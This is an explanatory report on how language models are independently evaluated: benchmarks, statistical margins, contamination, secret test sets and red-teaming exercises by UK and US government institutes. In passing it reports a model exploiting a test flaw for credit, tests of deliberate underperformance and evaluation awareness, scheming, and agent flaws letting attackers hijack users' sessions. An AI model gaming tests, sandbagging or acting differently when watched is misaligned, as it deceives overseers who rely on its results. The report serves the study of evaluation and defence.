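# Independent evaluation of language models, and what its absence means for models that governments use

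## What an evaluation is and who carries it out

Independent evaluation of a language model is testing by someone other than the company that built the model or the organisation that uses it. A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in response, such as an answer, a summary, software or an instruction to another program. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models, and businesses, schools and government departments use them. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to one year behind the best.

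A language model's behaviour comes from training, not from rules written by a programmer. The developer sets up a large network of numbers, called weights, and runs a training procedure that adjusts them until the network predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. The code that runs the finished network is fairly short and would look much the same for a safe model and an unsafe one, because the difference is in the weights. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a network, but they cannot yet tell from the weights how it will respond when someone asks for legal advice or for help making a nerve agent. So they test it by giving it tasks and recording what it does. *AI Safety Evaluations*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that the question of how safe a model is has no perfect answer, but calls such tests the best tool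 available for assessing the risks.

### The model and the system

People usually use a language model through a chat window or an office program, where the developer has added standing instructions, filters, tools such as web search, and some kind of memory. The trained network is the model, and the network together with these additions is the system. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) similarly distinguishes between a component considered apart from any use and the same component in an application.

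The setup in which a model is tested changes its results, sometimes by a lot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how a setup that tracks progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never finishes in a simpler setup. Results can also depend on how many tokens (fragments of words) the model is allowed to read and write. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, on a practice network built for simulated attacks, raising this allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved a model's performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest allowance. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort they put into getting a model's best performance.

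A score therefore measures how a model performs in a particular setup, with a particular budget. If a ministry runs the same model with different instructions and filters, it is running a different system, and the published score may not hold for it.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between evaluation, verification and auditing, terms that companies and journalists use loosely. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it, such as counting how often a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose. Verification means finding out whether a particular claim is true, such as the developer's figure for how much computing power went into training. In a frontier AI audit, the auditor verifies the developer's claims and evaluates its systems and practices against a standard, with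 deep access to non-public information.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, describes an audit as establishing how far an object meets specified requirements, and says that someone must define those requirements before the audit starts. By that definition, very few people have audited a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, though they counted one review, of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, as among the first at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. The word is used more loosely in "bias audit", the usual name for a test of whether a system treats groups of people or political viewpoints differently without justification, since many of these tests have no agreed standard behind them.

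### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC sort testers by their relation to what they test. Testing is first-party when the organisation that provides the product does it, second-party when the tester has a user's interest in the product, as a purchaser does, and third-party when the tester is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Testing by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant works on the developer's behalf and under its direction, because the developer controls the work.

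Under the ISO definition, some of what AI companies describe as third-party work is first-party. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists three jobs for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the same claims by methods the assessor chooses, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A biologist brought in to run tests under the developer's direction is a first-party tester, whatever the contract calls the arrangement.

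Writers on AI use "second-party" differently. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, it means contracted by the developer, and the scheme leaves out the customer. The ISO sense suits governments better, because a government that buys a model is a customer whose interests differ from both the vendor's and the public's.

A third-party evaluator is outside the company that developed the model but may still depend on it for income, the choice of tests, or permission to publish. Independent evaluation means third-party evaluation in which the developer controls none of these. How often this happens is disputed.

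Most rules do not require independent evaluation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on evaluation and verification and found that 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow evaluation by an independent third party. Some provisions allow either, so they are counted in both groups.

### The main evaluators

A few organisations do most of the outside testing that people cite. CSET's *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?* describes one of them, METR, as a nonprofit third-party evaluator. METR studies what models can do on their own, and is best known for estimating the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model covertly subverting its developers to pursue goals they did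 not intend.

Two government bodies do similar work. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, including hacking. It paused its riskiest hacking tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it could resume most of its testing. The American body, CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Until autumn 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified tests of capabilities relevant to national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

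Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They mostly test models that anyone can already use, and they publish the scores side by side.

### A hard case: the government as tester and buyer

In 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). If another department of the US government then buys one of those models, is CAISI's test a third-party test?

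CAISI clearly meets only one of the two conditions in the ISO definition. It is independent of the developer, which neither owns nor directs it. But the government it belongs to now has a user's interest in the product, and ISO/IEC expressly list central government purchasing bodies, and even some regulators, among those who represent users. The testers and the buyers sit in different departments, but this only slightly strengthens the case for CAISI's independence, because the ISO vocabulary defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and both departments answer to the same president. NIST also requires the centre to coordinate with the Department of Defense on methods and assessments.

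When a government tests a model that one of its own departments uses, the tester is a third party to the developer but not to the deployer. Its results can serve as an outside check on the vendor's claims, but not on the department's decision to use the model, because there the government is assessing itself. This need not make the testing worse, since a buyer has good reason to find faults before paying, but it has less reason to publish them afterwards.

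A government can have a competitor's interest as well as a buyer's. The same centre assesses models from rival countries, and NIST expects it to help secure American dominance of international standards. The three-party scheme has no name for a competitor's interest, though a reader of the results would want to know about it.

### How an evaluation of a new model usually runs

An evaluation begins with a claim about a model. Developers' safety policies typically set thresholds, such as the point at which a model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer wants to show that its new model falls below the threshold or that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI distinguishes claims about what a model can do, claims about how well its safeguards hold, and claims that one model outperforms another. The right test depends on the claim. Finding out what a model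 can do at its best requires the strongest credible setup, while a fair comparison requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model, even if some then perform below their best.

The evaluator and the developer then agree on access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says the agreement should cover what the evaluator may see and whom it may question, how it will keep the information secure, how both sides will handle conflicts of interest, and what legal protection the evaluator has. Brundage and colleagues found that the two sides almost always negotiate a one-off confidential contract, and that outsiders rarely learn its terms. Most evaluators can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Public benchmarkers can skip this stage, since they can wait for the release and use the product like anyone else.

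An outside evaluator and a company may have no agreement at all. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluation mostly happens when a company opts in or pays for it. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relayed reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give the UK institute access to its newest models. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

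The evaluator then tests the model with benchmarks, red-teaming (a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make the system fail or cause harm), and sometimes a bias audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators usually have a few weeks at most, and often only days. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) adds that evaluators often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can send through it, so they reach the cap before they finish testing.

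People also need to check raw scores, because a model can get credit without doing the task. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first estimate suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting a flaw in the test. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The developer usually sees the findings before the public does, so that it can point out anything the evaluator may have misunderstood and try to fix the problems found. British and American government testers have both found safety problems that developers fixed before release. However, the developer can also use this time to pressure the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions.

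An evaluation should end with a report. OpenAI recommends that the report state the claim, the exact system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods, and the checks for distorted results. Many evaluations are reported in far less detail. Often the only public account is a passage in the developer's system card (also called a model card), the document in which a company describes its model, the tests run on it, and its known risks. Some evaluators publish longer accounts.

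Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. In the policies that the Frontier Model Forum describes, the company's own teams judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An outside evaluator supplies evidence for that judgement but cannot veto it.

This order is starting to change. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that outside tests have often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although some of the worst risks may arise months earlier, while the company is using the model internally. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), welcomes the terms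 but judges that they fall short of the promise.

### Published, secret or absent

Seen from outside, a model can be in one of three states.

Some models have published evaluations, which means that an outsider has tested the model and other people can read and dispute the method and results. One example is CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Another is Apollo's test of whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it had reason to think that high scores would block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, that is, of whether its aims match its developers' intentions. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Because Apollo published both findings, readers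 can weigh one against the other.

Outsiders have evaluated some other models, but the public cannot read the evaluations. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Google DeepMind often mentioned third-party assessments of its models without naming the assessors, and nobody outside could tell how rigorous the work was or whether the assessors were free to discuss it. The public at least knew that testing had taken place. If a test's existence is also secret, the public cannot distinguish the tested model from an untested one, even though the two may differ a great deal.

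No one outside the developer evaluates the remaining models. The developer may have tested them thoroughly or hardly at all, and outsiders can rely only on its account. A model that a company keeps for internal use can easily fall into this group.

Whether a model has been independently evaluated depends on which version of the model and which question about it one has in mind. A published test of hacking ability does not measure political bias. Developers also change their systems often, frequently without giving outsiders a chance to test the new version first, so a model with a published evaluation in March may by May have been replaced by a version that no outsider has examined.

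## Capability benchmarks and what a score shows

Much of what outsiders know about a model's abilities comes from capability benchmarks. (Other benchmarks measure bias.) Every model gets the same tasks and scoring rule, and the result is usually a single percentage. That percentage also depends on which tasks the makers chose and the conditions in which the model attempted them, so scores can be less comparable than they look.

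### Building and running a benchmark

Benchmark makers start with an ability and look for tasks that require it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI wanted to measure expert academic knowledge and reasoning, because the best models had nearly reached full marks on older exams. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented the resulting benchmark, which has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, according to Epoch AI. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions and competed for a prize pool of $500,000. The organisers tried the submissions on leading models, kept the ones the models failed, and put those through two rounds of expert review. Scale AI also removed questions whose answers were easy to find with a web search.

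The organisers had removed any question that the models of late 2024 could answer, so those models were certain to score badly on the rest. The best of them scored 8%, but this does not mean it knew 8% of what experts know.

Each task also needs an answer key and a grader. A short program can mark a multiple-choice question, and software tasks usually come with automatic tests that the new code must pass. Most questions in Humanity's Last Exam need a short written answer, so a second language model compares the answer with the key. Artificial Analysis has language models mark each long piece of office work against a list of criteria. It uses graders from three companies because a grader may favour work by models from its own family.

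The tester then sets the test conditions. Artificial Analysis runs Humanity's Last Exam with the official instructions, which ask the model for an explanation, an answer and a level of confidence. If the connection to a model fails, Artificial Analysis tries again up to 30 times. The score is the share of questions the model gets right on its first attempt.

Scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable when different organisations run it. The data company Surge AI built GDP.pdf, a test in which models answer questions about long professional documents. Surge AI gives each model the original file. Artificial Analysis uses the same tasks but gives models extracted text and page images, and it uses a different grader. It warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Surge AI's.

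### Budget, tries and tools

The same model can score very differently on the same questions, depending on how much computing time it uses to reason before it answers. With many models, the user or tester chooses this setting. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash got 55.0% right at the minimal setting, 81.3% at the low setting and 83.8% at the high one. A reader who sees only the model's name and a percentage cannot tell which setting the tester used.

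The number of tries matters about as much. Kelly and colleagues had each model attempt every task six times. On a single try, the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 68.7% of the time. If one success in four tries is enough, its score rises to 83.6%, and if all four must succeed, it falls to 52.6%. All three figures come from the same answers, and which one matters depends on the use. OpenAI recommends that testers also report the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can afford to keep trying.

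Tools can change what a test measures. A model with web search can look up a fact that a model without it has to recall. In FrontierCode, a programming test based on real software projects, Artificial Analysis gives an attempt a score of zero if a scanner detects the model looking up the solution.

Safety filters caused a similar problem with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The filters blocked some questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, and Anthropic offered testers a fallback that sent blocked questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) enabled the fallback and recorded its use in about 8% of tasks, so part of Fable 5's score came from Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top in tests with the fallback, but much lower where testers counted refusals as failures. Which result is relevant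 depends on whether someone is buying the system with the fallback or wants to know what Fable 5 itself will answer.

### How much of a difference is chance

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, which is 80%. The makers could have written many other questions of the same kind, and a different 500 would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a proportion p and n independent questions it is

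√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, so here it is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points, or roughly 76.5% to 83.5%.

If a rival scores 83% on a test of the same size, its standard error is about 1.7 points. If the two results are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 2.5 points. The rival's lead is therefore 3 points plus or minus 4.8, which ranges from about 2 points behind to 8 points ahead. The rival may well be better, but a lead this small could be due to chance. Each model would need to answer about 1,300 questions for the interval around a 3-point lead to exclude zero.

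Usually, though, both models answer the same 500 questions, and a tester who compares them question by question can learn more. Suppose the answers fall out like this:

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First model right** | 390 | 10 |
| **First model wrong** | 25 | 75 |

The totals are still 400 and 415. The 465 questions on which the models agree don't show which is better, so the comparison depends on the other 35, of which the rival won 25. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 60 tests. The margin of error on the 3-point lead shrinks from 4.8 points to 2.3, so the lead is now larger than the margin.

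The gain comes from the overlap in the two models' mistakes. Some questions are hard for every model, and comparing the models question by question removes that shared difficulty. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two models would disagree on about 151 questions instead of 35, and the margin would go back to 4.8 points. Real models' mistakes do overlap. In one group of four similar tasks about spatial relations, Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models failed the same task, while the other three caused few failures.

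This comparison requires results for every question, which are seldom published. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* is one attempt to supply them. It is a table of models' results on 1,792 of the exam's questions, but only 39% of its cells are filled.

Rankings are often less certain than they look. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) also reports results on a second test, APEX-Agents, where Claude Fable 5 came second with 45.0% (±4.1 points) and Claude Opus 4.8 came third with 42.5% (±4.0). If these are 95% margins and the results are independent, the 2.5-point gap between the two models has a margin of about 5.7 points, so their order could be due to chance. Fable 5's 4.6-point gap to the leader, Gemini 3.5 Flash at 49.6%, is also within the margin.

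The simple formula can also make a score look more precise than it is, because it assumes that the questions are independent. The 544 tasks in Humanity's First Exam come in 136 groups of four near-copies, and a model that fails one task is somewhat more likely to fail the others in its group. Kelly and colleagues therefore calculated most of their margins of error by drawing whole groups at random, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the score varied from draw to draw.

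### When the score measures something else

A large benchmark can measure the wrong thing precisely. The margin of error covers only random variation from sampling, and five other problems can mislead a reader no matter how many questions the benchmark has.

Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions, or close variants of them, in training, or can find the answers online during the test. Developers train models on much of the public web, so a published benchmark can end up in the training data by accident. The model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. OpenAI advises testers to use private or newly written tasks where they can, and to check whether a model reproduces details of a task before it has solved it. Another check is to change a detail of a familiar puzzle, because a model that has only learned the original answer would appear to be reasoning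 if it were given the original puzzle. In about 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, the model had solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle or had accepted a false premise.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it can no longer tell them apart. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) gave this as a reason for writing a harder exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, since models already scored above 90% on the popular test MMLU. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test, GPQA Diamond, from its overall index in September for the same reason. It still includes a physics test, CritPt, but counts only 40 of the 70 problems, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. Such changes make it easier to tell models apart,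 but they also lower every model's score, so a reader who does not know about them may think that the models have got worse.

Answer keys are sometimes wrong. If the key is wrong on 5% of questions, a model that always gives the true answer scores 95%. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), the research organisation FutureHouse checked text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question was about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key gave oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and the element may not be a gas.

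Choosing hard questions by keeping only those that models fail makes this problem worse. If the answer key is wrong, a right answer is marked as a failure, so the question is kept. Humanity's First Exam used a similar filter. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of tasks that had passed it and that most of their human testers could solve. They threw out 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong answers and similar faults. Without that audit, a large part of the models' apparent unreliability would have come from the makers' mistakes.

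Selective reporting can mislead even when every published score is correct. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who type a question and pick the better of two answers from unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site let some developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. A few large companies also received far more of the site's data, which they could use to train models to win votes. The site's operators disputed some of the figures and replied that a developer does not treat its rivals unfairly by submitting more versions than they do.

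Testing more versions of a model tends to raise the best score, even if all the versions are equally capable. Suppose a developer has ten versions, each with a true score of 80%, and tests each on a separate random set of 500 questions. The best of the ten will score about 82.8% on average, so the developer gains almost 3 points by reporting only that result. Outsiders ran Chatbot Arena, but that did not prevent the problem, because the developers still decided which results the public saw.

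Finally, a benchmark may not test the skills that a job requires. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) notes that evaluation methods can vary significantly between fields and uses. A score on an exam with short, settled answers is little evidence of whether a model can summarise a disputed benefits claim without omitting an important fact.

Exams work for people partly because human abilities tend to go together. An employer can assume that someone with a physics doctorate can count the mugs on a table. That assumption fails for models. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models on 19 kinds of task and found a rank correlation of −0.64, which means that models tended to do worse on the tasks people found easier. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models struggled to count objects and read text in pictures,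 which people found easy. The researchers had picked tasks that at least one model failed, which may exaggerate the contrast, but the result is still a reason not to infer that a model has simple abilities from its scores on hard exams.

### How fast scores age

In less than two years, language models went from failing most questions on Humanity's Last Exam to answering most of them correctly. The best model in the first paper, from January 2025, scored 8%. By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 53% in Artificial Analysis's testing, with the fallback. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

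The rise from 8% to 74.2% reflects more than growing ability. The later model had tools, and the questions had been public for more than a year and a half, so some may have been in its training data. The grading also changed over that period. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that more robust grading had slightly raised scores on several tests.

Even so, most of the rise is probably real. Over the same period, models also did much better on newly written and private tests, and in November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof could not have been in any training data. A score from early 2025 is therefore almost useless to a buyer choosing a model at the end of 2026.

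The exam's makers have since released a new version, HLE-Diamond. They cleaned and corrected the original questions with help from researchers in each subject and cut the set to 1,000. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, so readers can see whether a model does well because it knows obscure facts or because it can reason. The new version does less to address contamination, because its questions come from the public exam and are also public.

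In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). That score is not directly comparable with Fable 5.2's 74.2%, because Opus 5.5 had no tools and answered different questions. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing even its own results on the two versions of the exam, because it runs the older one without images, while HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images.

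### The ceiling and the floor

Most benchmarks measure the hardest work a model can do when things go well. Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam to measure what a model does every time, using tasks simple enough that any failure would be surprising.

The researchers collected social media posts in which people showed leading models making silly mistakes, and sorted the mistakes by skill. They then wrote new tasks for each skill and kept those that at least one of five models failed at least once in four tries. For each task they wrote variants that changed the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture, but not the logic or difficulty. Four people attempted each original task without a calculator or other aids, and the researchers dropped every task that fewer than three of them solved. After the audit, 136 groups remained, each with one original and three variants.

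Each model attempted every task six times. From those attempts the researchers calculated a ceiling, which is how often four tries would include at least one success, and a floor, which is how often all four would succeed. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83% on that task. Its ceiling is 100%, because any four of the six attempts must include a success. Its floor is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four attempts leave out the failure. The strictest measure applies the floor to a group of four versions of a task, so a model must succeed on every version four times.

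| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All four tries on all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest measure, which required them to be right all sixteen times. Small gaps between models on a single try became large on that measure. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strictest measure.

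How a model fails matters as well as how often. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random, its 97.8% accuracy would let it get all sixteen tries at a task right only about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, because it repeatedly failed the same few tasks and was almost perfectly consistent on the rest. Users can learn to avoid tasks that a model always gets wrong, but unpredictable failures make a model harder to use safely, because a trial run may go well and the next hundred runs may not. Averaged over the 18 models, consistent and unpredictable failures each accounted for about half the shortfall.

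About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and more reasoning time did little to prevent these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score on the strictest measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. An office using a model to read scanned forms cannot count on fixing such errors by paying for more computing time.

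These figures do not show that models are less reliable than people. People got 90.8% of the original tasks in the final set right on a single try, which is below the best models' scores, even though the researchers had already removed the tasks that people found hardest. Nobody asked the same people to do four versions of each task four times, so there is no human floor to compare with. The tasks are also a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary use, because the researchers selected tasks that a model had got wrong. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting tasks, so the weaknesses are not limited to the models used for the selection.

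A test for dangerous abilities should measure the best a model can do, because a person trying to make a weapon may need only one good answer and can discard the failures. A department that runs a model on every letter it receives has to deal with the failures too, so it needs to know how badly the model can perform. A vendor's headline score is usually closer to the model's best performance than to its worst.

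### Secret test questions

The surest way to prevent contamination is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that does this, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, or AITE (NIST, 2026). A different part of the agency from CAISSI runs it. An organisation such as a laboratory or a public agency gives NIST a private dataset and a task to perform on it. Participating developers submit their models, and NIST runs them all on the hidden data and scores them in the same way. Under the NIST (2026) road map, a public leaderboard will show each model's name, scores and margins of uncertainty.

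The programme is still small. It started with three image-analysis tasks, from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from a single model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks and eventually to include sensitive government data that it could never publish. For now, NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting a model's results to carry over to new data and tasks. A tax office would learn very little from a model's high place on the leaderboard about how well it answers taxpayers' letters.

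A secret test gives outsiders a score that a developer could not have inflated by training on the questions, and perhaps results on realistic data that privacy or security would otherwise keep out of any test. But outsiders cannot check the questions, so they have to trust the host to have caught ambiguous wording and wrong answers in the key. FutureHouse could find the errors in Humanity's Last Exam only because the questions and answers were public. Outsiders also cannot judge how closely the tasks in a secret test resemble their own work. NIST publishes descriptions of its tasks, which helps with that comparison but not with finding errors in the key.

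Secrecy does not prevent selective reporting either. AITE is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to take part, and readers cannot tell why a model is missing from the leaderboard.

Some test makers publish part of a test and keep the rest secret. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 tasks, chosen so that models rank almost the same on the public part as on the whole. Outsiders can inspect these examples, and a model that later does much better on the public tasks than on the secret ones will arouse suspicion. But Google holds the other 432 tasks, its own models compete on the leaderboard, and a Google model also grades the answers. OpenAI's models took first and second place, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but outsiders cannot inspect most of the questions to make sure. That is one reason to prefer a host like NIST, which has no competing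 models.

Keeping questions secret is also hard. Most leading models run only on their developers' or cloud partners' computers, so a tester has to send the questions there. After the first run, the questions stay secret only if the company does not keep them or train on them, and the tester usually has only a contract or a privacy setting to rely on.

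## Red-teaming and what a failure to find problems shows

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for a model's failures. Testers use it because a benchmark score does little to predict what happens when a user tries to make a model misbehave. A benchmark uses tasks fixed in advance, while a red team changes its approach after each attempt, follows up whatever looks promising, and produces a list of problems. Two teams seldom try the same things, so a model in which one team found three problems is not necessarily safer than one in which another team found ten.

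Red-teaming resembles the penetration testing of ordinary software, in which hired testers try to break into a company's programs or network. A penetration tester mostly looks for mistakes in code or configuration, such as a private page that opens without a password. The same input usually has the same effect, and correcting the mistake removes that way in. A language model's output is partly random, so the same request may fail a hundred times and then work. And because there is no faulty line of code to correct, the developer has to retrain the model or add a filter, which may make the problem rarer without ending it.

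Developers also ask specialists to find out how much a model knows. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls this expert probing and treats it as separate from red-teaming, which tests particular safeguards. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out online tasks for its user, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful, so that they could judge its help without having to get past safeguards. The experts worked through biological scenarios of their own and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

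Their scores for novices were still the opinions of people who are not novices. A red team can show that a model will give out forbidden instructions, but finding out whether a beginner could use them requires a trial. Researchers recruit beginners, randomly assign some to use the model and the rest to work without it, and compare how many in each group complete the task.

### How an exercise runs

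The testers start by naming a harm and an attacker. Suppose a benefits office wants to let claimants ask a chatbot about their cases. One possible harm is that someone obtains another person's file. The attacker might be a claimant's former partner with an ordinary account and a free evening, or a criminal gang with programmers and a budget. If a few amateurs spend an evening trying to get a file and fail, the office has some evidence that the former partner would fail too, but almost none that the gang would.

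The testers and the developer then agree on what access the testers will have. A real attacker would have only the public product but may have months to attack it, while a red team often has days. Giving the testers extra access makes up for some of the missing time. A version without safeguards helps them interpret a failed attack, because they can see whether a filter stopped it or the model could not do the task anyway.

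Both people and software search for flaws. A person can notice an odd reply and work out what it implies, while a program can try thousands of variations and repeat each one many times. Some developers also pay members of the public to report flaws. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), these schemes produce many varied reports, but specialist teams are better at finding subtle problems that require deep technical knowledge.

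Next, the testers grade each problem by severity, based on how bad the harm would be, how often the attack works, how much skill it takes, whether the developer would notice and how general the attack is. A trick that unlocks one answer matters less than a universal jailbreak, which is a general way around a model's safety rules.

The testers report their findings to the developer privately, because publishing a working attack before the developer has fixed the problem would help real attackers. The public usually gets a general description later, if it gets one, so outsiders can seldom check the severity grades.

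After the developer fixes a weakness, the testers should retry the original attack and variants of it, because a narrow fix may block only the exact version in the report. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking the single attack. A good retest also includes ordinary requests, since a developer can stop almost any attack by making the system refuse nearly everything.

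### The joint exercises of 2025

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American centre, then called CAISI, carried out some of the best-documented red-teaming exercises so far. Both worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two pieces of work. In the larger one, AISI specialists in red-teaming and biological security tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. They started in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, meeting OpenAI's staff about once a week. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections on request so the testers could examine one part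 at a time.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product and how it enforced its policies, and by further training some of the classifiers that flag harmful content. They repeated this cycle of testing and fixing several times. OpenAI says that by the end, AISI judged the safeguards to be much stronger. AISI's team could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

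In the other exercise, in July, a CAISI team with expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents tested ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had given the team early access, and the team later attacked the released product. It found two new security flaws that, under certain conditions, would have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

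Both institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's safeguards on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic gave them design documents, lists of known weaknesses, live scores from its classifiers, and versions of the models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. The teams were in contact every day during critical phases. Anthropic describes several kinds of weakness that the testers found and says it used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, but it does not say how many weaknesses they found or how long it took to find them.

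These exercises are good evidence that outside testers can find serious problems that a developer has missed. OpenAI counts more than 5,000 hours of testing of its biological safeguards in other campaigns, and AISI still reported many problems. But the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. AISI's testers had information that real attackers would lack and were exempt from the bans that attackers would face, and OpenAI says that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without these advantages.

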